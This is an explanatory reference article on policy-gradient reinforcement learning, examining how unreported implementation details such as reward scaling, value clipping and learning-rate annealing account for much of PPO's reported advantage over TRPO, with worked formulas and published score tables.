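# Implementation details as the source of gains in reinforcement learning and model training

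## How policy-gradient training works, and what counts as an implementation detail

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, an environment returns a numerical reward, and the training software changes the model so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers developed these methods largely on video games and simulated robots, and now use closely related ones to train language models. A paper in this field typically proposes one new idea, often a new formula for the quantity that training maximizes, and reports a higher score than an older method on standard tasks. But the score depends on the whole program, and the new formula may take up only a few lines of it. The rest handles tasks such as rescaling the data, setting the network's starting values and cutting off extreme numbers, and it often differs between the two methods as well. When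 it does, a higher score alone doesn't show which part of the code caused the improvement.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that papers often compare algorithms written in different code bases, so a reader cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of its implementation. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, suspect that peer review contributes to this problem because reviewers reward technical novelty, while gains often come from tuning, data preparation or small optimization tricks.

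### The training loop

Much of the evidence concerns policy-gradient methods. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. In practice it is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, written θ. For a simulated robot, the state might be the joint angles and the action might be a set of motor forces. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The return is the total reward from one attempt, often with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return.

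Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the method at the centre of the best-known case. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe its loop roughly as follows:

1. Collect behaviour. The current policy acts in N parallel copies of the environment for T steps each, and the program stores what happened.
2. Estimate, for each of the N × T actions, how much better or worse it was than the policy's average action in that state.
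3. Update the parameters, going over the stored data several times in small batches ("minibatches").
4. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

The quantity in step 2 is the advantage. Its definition needs a value function V(s), the return that the policy can expect from state s onwards, which the program learns as a prediction. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, the advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). An estimate of it, Â, then enters the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters so that expected reward rises:

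$$\hat g = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{NT} \hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The sum runs over the N × T stored steps, and π_θ(a_i | s_i) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took at step i. The term with ∇ is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability. Each step contributes a change in that direction if its advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Later formulas write an average over sampled steps as Ê and use t for the step.

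V(s) is an example of a baseline, a quantity subtracted from the reward signal to make the gradient estimate less noisy. (Many papers also use "baseline" for the older method in a comparison; "comparison method" avoids the confusion.) For example, suppose a policy picks between two actions with equal probability, and they earn 101 and 99 points. With one parameter and the usual logistic formula, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the worse. A single sample then gives an estimate of +50.5 or −49.5, and only the average over many samples approaches the correct value, +0.5. With a baseline of 100, every sample gives +0.5.

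The average stays the same because a baseline b(s) that ignores the chosen action cancels out:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general version, in which the baseline may depend on the state and on anything that came before the action. If the baseline b depends on the action itself, we can no longer move it outside the sum, and the estimate generally needs a correction term.

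Without that correction the result is a biased estimator, one whose average over many samples differs from the quantity it is meant to estimate. Noise shrinks as samples accumulate and bias does not, so training can settle on a poor policy however much data it gets. Researchers nevertheless accept some bias on purpose. The generalized advantage estimator from the same paper combines one-step prediction errors δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where r_t is the reward, into

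$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With λ = 1, the estimate uses all the observed rewards, so it is noisy but not biased by errors in V. With λ = 0, it uses one observed reward and relies on V for all later rewards, so it is much less noisy but biased wherever V is wrong. PPO's code uses a version that stops at the end of each T-step segment.

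### How TRPO and PPO limit each update

The stored data come from the old policy. As the parameters change, the policy would visit different states and the advantages would change, so the estimates become less reliable. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), which introduced TRPO, uses a substitute for the true return, computed on the old policy's states. A small enough step that improves the substitute also improves the true return. To determine how small, the paper proves that the true return is at least the substitute minus C times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. The constant is C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)², where A_max is the largest absolute advantage. For γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times A_max, so the penalty would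 permit only tiny steps.

TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, and the worst state with an average over states:

$$\max_\theta\ \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\right)\right] \le \delta$$

The probability ratio ρ_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t | s_t)/π_old(a_t | s_t) compares the action's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that produced the data. The update makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, while keeping the policy's average change in behaviour at or below δ. The region within that limit is the trust region.

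Solving this problem takes a fairly elaborate procedure, with a quadratic approximation of the constraint at every update. PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective, so that ordinary gradient steps suffice:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function leaves the ratio alone inside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end. The PPO paper suggests ε = 0.2, a range from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.20 and the updated policy gives it 0.26, a ratio of 1.3. What happens next depends on the sign of the advantage:

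| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | zero |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | lowers the action's probability |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | raises the action's probability |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero |

With advantage +1, the minimum is the constant 1.2. Small parameter changes don't affect it, so the action contributes nothing more to the update. With advantage −1, the policy has become more likely to take an action it should avoid, and the minimum keeps the unclipped term, whose gradient makes that action less likely. Ratio clipping therefore removes the incentive to extend a change that already looks good, while still allowing the update to reverse a mistake.

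Clipping does not enforce a limit in the way TRPO's constraint is meant to. Every ratio equals 1 at the start of an update, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, and an action whose own gradient is zero can still change probability because other actions share the same parameters. *Proximal Policy Optimization*, OpenAI's guide to one of its implementations, warns that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one and notes that implementations use different tricks to guard against this. OpenAI's version stops the update once the mean KL divergence passes a threshold, a rule that is not part of the clipped objective.

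The formulas are old for the field but still in use. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on TRPO's bound to train language models, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from PPO's clipped objective. GRPO, a 2024 relative of PPO for language models, has no value function and computes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt.

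### What counts as an implementation detail

An implementation detail is a choice in the code that changes what the program computes and that the paper omits or mentions only in passing. Ratio clipping changes the computation, but it doesn't qualify because it is the PPO paper's main subject. TRPO's two departures from its own theory don't qualify either, because the TRPO paper explains both. OpenAI's early halt is an implementation detail relative to the PPO paper.

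*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of PPO's gain over TRPO to implementation details. It uses a narrower term, "code-level optimizations", for details added to improve training. A bug can also be an implementation detail. If it changes the computation and the paper reporting the results doesn't mention it, the score still reflects the bug, whatever the programmer intended.

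An implementation detail can be a step that the paper leaves out. For example, the official PPO code normalizes advantages within each minibatch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This step is not in the clipped objective, but *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a checklist compiled from that code, includes it. Suppose a minibatch contains three actions with advantages of 1, 2 and 3. The formula alone would raise the probability of all three. After normalization, the advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so the update lowers the probability of the first action.

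In other cases, the paper gives a formula but the code contradicts it. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), a dataset of mismatches between papers and code, includes an example of a network layer that, according to its paper, multiplies its input by one set of learned numbers and adds another. The code first passes both sets through a sigmoid function, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, so the layer can never amplify its input or shift it downwards. A contradiction like this is easier to find than an omission, at least in principle, because the paper has a line to check the code against.

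A detail can also come from a library default, without anyone deciding on it. Adam, the optimizer in most of this work, divides each parameter's average gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size plus a small constant. According to the ICLR Blog Track checklist, the official PPO code sets that constant to 0.00001, while PyTorch's default is a thousand times smaller and TensorFlow's is a hundred times smaller. The PPO paper does not mention it. For a parameter whose gradient stays near 0.00001, the official setting roughly halves the step that PyTorch's default would produce. Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude such small constants from their dataset as standard engineering, along with bugs and default settings that a user can change to match the paper. That seems reasonable for a catalogue of misleading papers, but it is less safe when explaining where a score came from, because the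 size of the effect then has to be measured by experiment.

Unequal tuning is the least code-like of the four kinds, though the chosen settings ("hyperparameters"), such as the step size, appear in the code. If a researcher tries ten settings for the new method and one for the comparison method, and the settings differ only by noise, the best of the ten will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Fresh runs of the winning setting would remove that part of the lead, which is one reason Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, recommend separate random seeds for tuning and testing. Fresh runs would not remove the real benefit of a better setting, which the comparison method might also have gained with more tuning. For one experiment, the PPO paper reports scores for three clipping ranges and four strengths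 of a fixed KL penalty. When a paper reports only the best score for each method, readers cannot tell how many attempts were made.

Results also vary by chance. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, and runs that differ only in their seed show how large this variation is. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to the network's random starting values and the different experience each run then gets. They compare judging an algorithm by a single run to judging a subspecies of rat by one rat in a maze, when one rat is too few to support conclusions about the subspecies.

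Running more seeds reduces the noise in a measured score but does not remove the effect of implementation details. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) expresses a measured score as the sum of the expected score of the experiment as specified, a systematic shift from choices that depart from the specification, and noise that averages to zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points and an unreported detail adds 5 points, the average over five seeds has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is enough to hide the detail's effect. With a hundred seeds, the standard error falls to 1 point, but the 5-point shift remains. Running a hundred seeds for each of two programs can therefore show clearly that the programs perform differently, but not which line of code is responsible.

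Some choices don't change the computation, such as the format of the log files. Engstrom and colleagues put the choice between PyTorch and TensorFlow in this class, as long as the programmer sets the defaults to match. Other choices seem to affect only speed but also change the computation, such as how many copies of the environment run in parallel. If the program collects 2,048 steps per update, one copy supplies a single stretch of 2,048 steps, while 256 copies supply stretches of 8. The advantage estimates use no rewards from beyond the end of a stretch, so with 256 copies they depend far more on the learned value function.

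### Ablation, factorial designs and interactions

Researchers usually find out what a component contributes through an ablation, in which they remove it or switch it off, train again, and compare the scores. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that papers often propose several changes at once without ablating them, so readers assume all of them are necessary when a single change may have produced the gain. They also caution that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. An ablation can show that the score depends on a component without showing why.

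Removing one part at a time can also give the wrong answer. There is an interaction when the effect of one change depends on whether another is present, as in these invented scores for a program with two optional changes, A and B:

| A | B | Score if each change needs the other | Score if either change is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 50 | 50 |
| on | off | 50 | 80 |
| off | on | 50 | 80 |
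| on | on | 80 | 80 |

If each change needs the other, removing either one from the full program lowers the score by 30 points, and adding the two losses would wrongly suggest a total gain of 60 points instead of 30. If either change is enough alone, removing just one has no effect, which could wrongly suggest that neither matters. All four rows are needed to see how the changes interact. An experiment that tests combinations of on and off settings in this way has a factorial design.

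Testing every combination takes too much computing power, since each added on-off choice doubles the number of combinations. Engstrom and colleagues list nine code-level optimizations in PPO but had the computing power to test all combinations of only four. That meant 16 configurations, each with five seeds and a range of step sizes, while all nine would have meant 512 configurations. Andrychowicz and colleagues study more than 50 choices, which would require about a quadrillion configurations even if each choice had only two options. They instead sort the choices into groups that they expect to interact, sample settings at random within one group at a time, and hold the rest fixed. They include the step size in every group because they suspect that it interacts with nearly everything. This design can still miss interactions between choices in different groups.

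## PPO and TRPO: separating the algorithm from nine changes in its code

Two experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced PPO gave reason to credit ratio clipping with the method's success. In the first, Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with a tuned implementation of TRPO and several other methods on simulated robots, and PPO scored highest on almost every task. In the second, they trained with and without clipping on seven of these tasks, using three seeds for each. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1, then averaged each variant's 21 runs. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, and the various KL penalties scored between 0.62 and 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than a random policy, because the scores on HalfCheetah were very low.

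Removing clipping hurt PPO badly, at least at the settings OpenAI used. But this doesn't explain why PPO beat TRPO, because the two programs also differed in other ways. Engstrom and colleagues went through OpenAI's public PPO code and found nine code-level optimizations that the usual TRPO code lacked and that the PPO paper left out or barely described. They added these to TRPO and removed them from PPO to see which scores changed.

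### The nine code-level optimizations

1. Value clipping limits how far the value function's prediction for a state can move in one update.
2. Reward scaling divides each reward by a running estimate of how much the discounted reward total varies.
3. Orthogonal initialization gives each layer starting weights whose rows or columns are perpendicular to one another, multiplied by a factor that differs from layer to layer. It replaces the software's default random weights.
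4. Learning-rate annealing shrinks the optimizer's step size as training goes on. OpenAI's code does this only for some tasks.
5. Reward clipping replaces any reward outside a set range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10, with the nearer end of the range.
6. Observation normalization shifts and rescales the numbers that describe the state, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1.
7. Observation clipping cuts those numbers off, usually at −10 and 10.
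8. Hyperbolic tangent activations squeeze the numbers passing between layers into the range from −1 to 1.
9. Global gradient clipping measures the length of the gradient over all parameters together and shrinks it to 0.5 if it is longer. For a gradient of length 2, the code multiplies every entry by 0.25.

Not all of these were equally hidden. Schulman and colleagues do mention the hyperbolic tangent, in a sentence about the network's size. For the value function, on the other hand, their paper gives a formula that the code contradicts. The paper minimizes the plain squared error (V_θ(s) − V_targ)², where V_targ is an estimate of the return. The code minimizes

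$$L^V = \max\left[\left(V_\theta(s) - V_{\text{targ}}\right)^2,\ \left(\operatorname{clip}\left(V_\theta(s),\ V_{\text{old}}(s)-\epsilon,\ V_{\text{old}}(s)+\epsilon\right) - V_{\text{targ}}\right)^2\right]$$

Here V_old(s) is the prediction before the update, and ε is the same number as in ratio clipping. Suppose ε is 0.2, the old prediction for a state is 10 and the target is 15. If the new prediction reaches 12, its squared error is 9. The clipped prediction is 10.2, with a squared error of 23.04. The loss uses the larger error, 23.04, which small parameter changes don't affect, so this state contributes nothing to the gradient. The prediction can therefore move only about 0.2 towards its target before the state stops contributing. If the prediction has moved the wrong way, to 9, the unclipped error of 36 is larger, and its gradient moves the prediction back towards the target.

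A limit of 0.2 on a probability ratio means the same thing on every task, but the effect of the same limit on changes in a predicted return depends on the size of the returns. It is loose if returns are around 1 and nearly freezes the value function if they are in the thousands. Value clipping therefore relies on reward scaling to bring the returns to a suitable size, which is a good reason to expect the two to interact.

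Reward scaling works as follows. The program keeps a running total of past rewards, discounted by age:

$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad R_0 = 0$$

The program keeps a discounted running total of rewards, R_t = γR_{t−1} + r_t, and divides each reward r_t by the standard deviation of all the totals so far before passing it to the training algorithm. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the totals are 1, 2.99 and 5.96. Their standard deviation is about 2.04, so the third reward enters training as 1.47. If a programmer multiplied all rewards by 1,000, the divisor would grow by the same factor and the scaled rewards wouldn't change. The program doesn't subtract the mean, so positive rewards stay positive. But the divisor changes as the policy improves, so the same behaviour can earn a different scaled reward early and late in training.

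Almost all of the nine changes would work equally well in TRPO. The exception is annealing the policy's learning rate, because TRPO derives the size of its policy step from the KL limit.

### Switching four details on and off

The full ablation covered the first four details on the list: value clipping, reward scaling, orthogonal initialization and annealing. For each of the 16 combinations, Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO on two tasks, Walker2d (a two-legged robot) and Humanoid, with five seeds at each of several learning rates. They then kept the learning rate with the best average reward for that combination. If all the combinations had shared one learning rate, some could have looked bad only because that rate suited others better.

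This left 80 agents per task. For each detail, they compared the final rewards of the 40 agents trained with it to those of the 40 trained without it. Reward scaling, annealing and initialization each made a clear difference, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest rewards within the tested settings. They did not list value clipping among the details that mattered, and it is the one detail on which Andrychowicz and colleagues, who trained 250,000 agents, disagree with them.

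Each group of 40 mixes eight combinations of the other three details, so a detail that helps a lot in some combinations and not at all in others would look like one with a moderate effect in all of them. The experiment's data could be used to separate these cases, but the published histograms show only one detail at a time.

### TRPO with the details and PPO without them

To compare the algorithms themselves, Engstrom and colleagues built two more programs. PPO-M (for "minimal") keeps the clipped objective but drops the code-level optimizations, and TRPO+ adds PPO's optimizations to TRPO. With ordinary PPO and TRPO, these form a two-by-two design that varies the algorithm and the optimizations, which are added or removed as a group. They trained at least 80 agents for each score and added a third task, Hopper, which uses a one-legged robot. The 95% confidence intervals in brackets come from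 resampling the trained agents 1,000 times.

| Method | Code-level optimizations | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | no | 2,791 [2,709, 2,873] | 2,043 [1,948, 2,136] | 586 [576, 596] |
| PPO-M | no | 2,735 [2,602, 2,866] | 2,142 [2,008, 2,279] | 674 [656, 695] |
| TRPO+ | yes | 3,050 [2,976, 3,126] | 2,466 [2,381, 2,549] | 1,030 [979, 1,083] |
| PPO | yes | 3,292 [3,157, 3,426] | 2,513 [2,391, 2,632] | 806 [785, 827] |

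The PPO scores are close to the 3,424 on Walker2d and 2,316 on Hopper obtained with OpenAI's own code, so a poor PPO implementation is unlikely to explain the pattern.

Adding the details raised the score for both algorithms on all three tasks, and the intervals with and without them never overlapped. The choice of algorithm had a less consistent effect. Without the details, TRPO and PPO-M were hard to tell apart on Walker2d and Hopper, while PPO-M was 88 points ahead on Humanoid. With the details, PPO led TRPO+ by 242 points on Walker2d, the two scored about the same on Hopper, and TRPO+ led by 224 points on Humanoid.

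Engstrom and colleagues summarize the table by taking, for each task, the larger of the two effects of switching algorithm and the larger of the two effects of adding the details, ignoring the sign. Switching algorithm changes reward by 242, 99 and 224 points, and adding the details changes it by 557, about 420 and 444. They conclude that once the details are fixed, the choice of algorithm doesn't seem to have a significant effect on reward. That conclusion is too strong, because the intervals for PPO and TRPO+ don't overlap on Walker2d or Humanoid. Ignoring the sign also means that TRPO+'s win on Humanoid counts as an "average algorithmic improvement" of 224 points, even though it is a loss for PPO.

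### How much of the gain came from the details

PPO beats TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d (3,292 − 2,791), and a reader of the 2017 paper would ask, more narrowly, how many of those points came from the implementation details.

We can get from TRPO to PPO by switching the algorithm first or by adding the details first, and the order changes how much of the gain we attribute to each. If we switch the algorithm first, the score falls by 56 points, and adding the details to PPO then raises it by 557. If we first add the details to TRPO, the score rises by 259, and switching the algorithm adds another 242. Because the two changes interact, no single number is the effect of the details. A reasonable compromise is to average each change's effect over both orders. With two contributors, this average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain.

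| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain, TRPO to PPO | 501 | 470 | 220 |
| Algorithm first: effect of the algorithm | −56 | 99 | 88 |
| Algorithm first: effect of the details | 557 | 371 | 132 |
| Details first: effect of the details | 259 | 423 | 444 |
| Details first: effect of the algorithm | 242 | 47 | −224 |
| Average effect of the details | 408 | 397 | 288 |
| Share of the total gain | 81% | 84% | 131% |

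These averages and shares were calculated for this reference from the published scores. Engstrom and colleagues claim only that the details produced most of the gain.

A share can exceed 100% because the other contribution can be negative. On Humanoid, averaged over the two orders, switching from TRPO to PPO lowers the score by 68 points and the details raise it by 288, for a net gain of 220.

The shares are less precise than they look. If we treat the four scores for a task as independent and use their intervals, the average effects on Walker2d and Hopper each have a margin of error of about 110 points. The average effect of the details (408 on Walker2d and 397 on Hopper) far exceeds that margin, but the algorithm's (93 and 73) does not, so these data are compatible with no average benefit from the clipped objective on either task. On Humanoid, the margin is about 30 points, and the algorithm's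 average effect of −68 is clearly negative.

### Why ratio clipping does not enforce a trust region

Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of an update, because every ratio is still 1. The size of this step depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the steepness of the objective. If the step is too large, clipping can affect only the later steps.

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) built a small task on which PPO finds a good policy and then loses it. The action is a single number, and the reward peaks between −1.0 and −0.8 and is random noise everywhere else. A policy that drew its actions from a normal distribution quickly found the peak and narrowed around it, but from about the tenth iteration it drifted away and the reward fell. This happened because a narrow distribution is very sensitive to individual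 samples. The gradient of the log-probability of an action a with respect to the mean μ is (a − μ)/σ², which has magnitude 1/σ when the action is one standard deviation from the mean. As σ shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, this magnitude grows from 10 to 100, and one unlucky sample can move the policy off the peak. The reward there is only noise, and the policy is too narrow to search widely for the peak.

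Later steps in the same update can also move an action's probability ratio further out of range after clipping has set its gradient to zero. Suppose the network represents two states similarly, and an action is clipped in one state but is still within range and has a positive advantage in the other. Raising the action's probability in the second state also raises it in the first. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) prove in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that, for a small enough step, the clipped ratio moves further out whenever the gradient of the whole objective points in a direction that moves it outwards. In a count over a million samples, that condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. Momentum in the optimizer worsens the problem by carrying earlier gradients forward. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) adds that a clipped sample has no gradient, so it does nothing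 to bring the policy back.

Even if clipping kept every sampled ratio in range, the KL divergence could still be large, because each ratio covers only the action that the policy took. For example, in a state with three actions, an update might change their probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001. If the policy sampled the first action, the ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence is about 1.37, more than ten times any of the limits that Engstrom and colleagues used for TRPO. The divergence grows without bound as the third action's new probability approaches zero. Wang and colleagues prove this generally for three or more discrete actions and for normal distributions.

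The measured ratios agree with the theory. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all tasks, against a nominal limit of 1.2. Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratios on Humanoid repeatedly exceeded the limit in PPO, PPO-M and TRPO, although TRPO is not designed to limit the ratio.

The average KL divergence between successive policies also stayed under control in PPO and PPO-M, relative to TRPO's limit of 0.07, at least for agents trained with the best settings. It rose throughout training in PPO-M, but in PPO it peaked about halfway and then fell. Both use the same clipped objective, so the difference must come from the code-level optimizations or the tuned settings. Annealing is a plausible cause, since smaller steps late in training would change the policy less, but Engstrom and colleagues did not test it separately.

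### PPO without ratio clipping

If clipping doesn't keep the policy close to the old one, PPO might work as well without it. Engstrom and colleagues tested this with PPO-NoClip, which keeps the code-level optimizations but sets ε so high that clipping never takes effect. It scored 2,867 [2,701, 3,024] on Walker2d, 2,371 [2,316, 2,424] on Hopper and 831 [798, 869] on Humanoid.

PPO-NoClip scores level with ordinary PPO on Humanoid. On Hopper it scores 142 points lower, with intervals that just overlap. On Walker2d it scores 425 points lower, a clear gap of 13%, so the paper's summary of "little difference" between the two holds only for Humanoid and perhaps Hopper. PPO-NoClip also scores higher than PPO-M on every task, although the intervals overlap on Walker2d, so the code details without clipping did at least as well as clipping alone.

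The score of −0.39 that PPO got without clipping in 2017 probably overstates how much PPO needs clipping. Schulman and colleagues searched over the clipping range and the strength of the KL penalty but kept the other settings fixed, so the version without clipping had nothing to tune. When Engstrom and colleagues searched for settings that suited PPO-NoClip, they ended up with a policy learning rate between 5 and 7.5 times lower than PPO's. A lower learning rate makes each step shorter, which also keeps the policy close to the old one.

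Some later evidence is more favorable to clipping. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) removed ratio clipping, value clipping and gradient clipping together and tuned the resulting program separately. It scored lower than full PPO on most of eight simulated robot tasks. Its KL divergence still stayed within bounds throughout training, so something other than a loss of the trust region was lowering the scores. The researchers attribute the bounded divergence to a small learning rate.

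Garg and colleagues propose that clipping protects the gradient from outliers. If the updated policy has a standard deviation 10% larger than the old one, an action three standard deviations from the mean has a ratio of about 2, and one five standard deviations out has a ratio of about 8. A few such samples can dominate the average gradient, and they become more common as the program takes more steps on the same data. To test this explanation, they turned off all three kinds of clipping, split each batch into blocks, and averaged the gradient within each block. They then used the geometric median of the block averages (the point with the smallest total distance to them), which outliers affect much less than a mean. This brought the score close to that of full PPO on seven of the eight tasks.

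PPO-NoClip did better in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, possibly because it kept some of these protections. It clipped gradients on every task, with limits of 0.1, 4 and 0.5, and also clipped rewards. Ratio clipping and gradient clipping may partly substitute for each other. If so, removing only one would make it look unimportant. None of these papers includes the factorial experiment that would settle the question.

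Stopping each update early is another substitute for clipping. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) dropped the clipping and ended each update when the average distance of the ratios from 1, measured after each pass over the data, exceeded 0.25. Over five seeds, this beat PPO by a wide margin on four of the simulated robots, including Walker2d and Humanoid, even though PPO had a tuned clipping range and an annealed learning rate. The method kept the normalization of observations, rewards and advantages, so the result is not evidence that the implementation details are unimportant.

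Sun and colleagues also tested ordinary PPO with the KL-based early stopping from OpenAI's guide, which raised its score substantially on four tasks. Early stopping isn't among the nine code-level optimizations because the code that Engstrom and colleagues examined doesn't use it. In the same experiments, PPO with a fixed learning rate failed to learn good policies on some tasks. Even when the learning rate was annealed, the ratios on Ant, a four-legged robot, ranged from 0.007 to 4.48, against a nominal range of 0.9 to 1.1. Annealing seems to produce part of the effect that the 2017 paper credits to clipping.

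### Unequal searches and a narrow set of tasks

The main weakness of the comparison between the four programs is that the search differed between them. Engstrom and colleagues gave PPO the standard set of details from OpenAI's code, but for TRPO+ and PPO-NoClip they searched over the details as well, because they had no reference code to copy the best set from. A search over more options tends to find a higher score. TRPO+ also gained a detail that PPO lacks, a schedule that changes the KL limit during training, as a counterpart to annealing. Its 224-point lead on Humanoid may therefore come partly from a better choice of details as well as from TRPO itself.

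Even without trusting the TRPO+ scores, we can estimate the contribution of the code details by switching the algorithm first, which uses only the scores for TRPO, PPO-M and PPO. In that order, the details account for 111% of the gain on Walker2d, 79% on Hopper and 60% on Humanoid. That is still most of the gain on each task, though the Humanoid share is much smaller than the average of 131%.

The bundle of nine changes is also less well defined than the list suggests. The ablation tests only four of them, so the effects of the other five are known only as part of the bundle. The paper's appendix lists a gradient-clipping limit of −1 for PPO, which probably means that gradient clipping was off for PPO, although it is one of the nine changes and TRPO+ used it. The first version of the study's PPO and TRPO code also had a bug, and Engstrom and colleagues thank Chloe Hsu, who led the paper on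 PPO's design choices, for finding it.

All three tasks involve simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine. The algorithm can matter more on other tasks. Hsu and colleagues tried a task with 100 discrete actions, where half earned nothing, one earned 1 on average, and the rest earned about 0.5. PPO with ratio clipping settled on a mediocre action in about half of the runs. It still failed in 15% of runs with a learning rate 100 times lower, while a version with a KL penalty found the best action in all 20 runs. Such failures tend not to show up in MuJoCo tasks, because those tasks have smooth rewards and sensible limits on the actions.

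Hsu and colleagues also doubled PPO's reward on Humanoid by replacing the normal distribution with a beta distribution, which is bounded. This change is not among the nine, and its effect is larger than any of theirs in the published results. PPO and TRPO both normally use the normal distribution, so comparing the two would never reveal how much depends on it.

### A later rerun with six tasks

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (Tomar, Shani and colleagues, 2020) mainly introduces another method, but it also contains the closest thing to an independent replication. For comparison, they ran TRPO and PPO, each in a minimal version and in a version with five of the details: value clipping, reward normalization, observation normalization, orthogonal initialization and annealing. The fuller version also changed the λ of the advantage estimator from 1 to 0.95, so the two versions differ in a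 setting that Engstrom and colleagues mostly held fixed. Each score is the average of five runs of 10 million steps, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Task | TRPO, minimal | PPO, minimal | TRPO, with details | PPO, with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,382 ± 445 | 1,281 ± 353 | 1,979 ± 672 | 2,051 ± 241 |
| Walker2d | 2,454 ± 171 | 424 ± 92 | 4,473 ± 558 | 1,490 ± 292 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,726 ± 690 | 617 ± 135 | 3,751 ± 910 | 2,041 ± 1,319 |
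| Ant | 1,716 ± 338 | −40 ± 33 | 4,682 ± 278 | 59 ± 133 |
| Humanoid | 449 ± 9 | 448 ± 56 | 4,414 ± 132 | 529 ± 47 |
| HumanoidStandup | 100,408 ± 12,564 | 96,068 ± 11,721 | 149,847 ± 2,632 | 97,223 ± 4,479 |

Tomar and colleagues present this as support for Engstrom and colleagues, and it does support one part of their result, that PPO's clipped objective isn't better than TRPO's constraint when both programs get the same details. TRPO is ahead in 11 of the 12 comparisons, although its lead on minimal Humanoid is a single point. The exception is Hopper with details, where the difference is well within the noise.

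The other part, that the details matter more than the algorithm, does not carry over. By Engstrom and colleagues' measure, the choice of algorithm had a larger effect than the details on four of the six tasks, with TRPO scoring higher. On Walker2d, for instance, adding the details raised TRPO's score by 2,019 points and PPO's by 1,066, while TRPO led PPO by 2,030 points without the details and by 2,983 with them. On four tasks, PPO with all the details scored below TRPO with none, so there was no gain over TRPO to divide between the algorithm and the details.

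Two differences in the set-up probably explain much of this. Tomar and colleagues used the settings from the PPO paper, while Engstrom and colleagues searched for settings for each task. Tomar and colleagues also trained for 10 million steps, while the 2017 comparison stopped at one million. On Ant, both methods scored about 1,000 after one million steps, but then TRPO kept improving and PPO collapsed. The two studies also differ widely on nominally the same method and task, with PPO and its details scoring 3,292 on Walker2d in one and 1,490 in the other.

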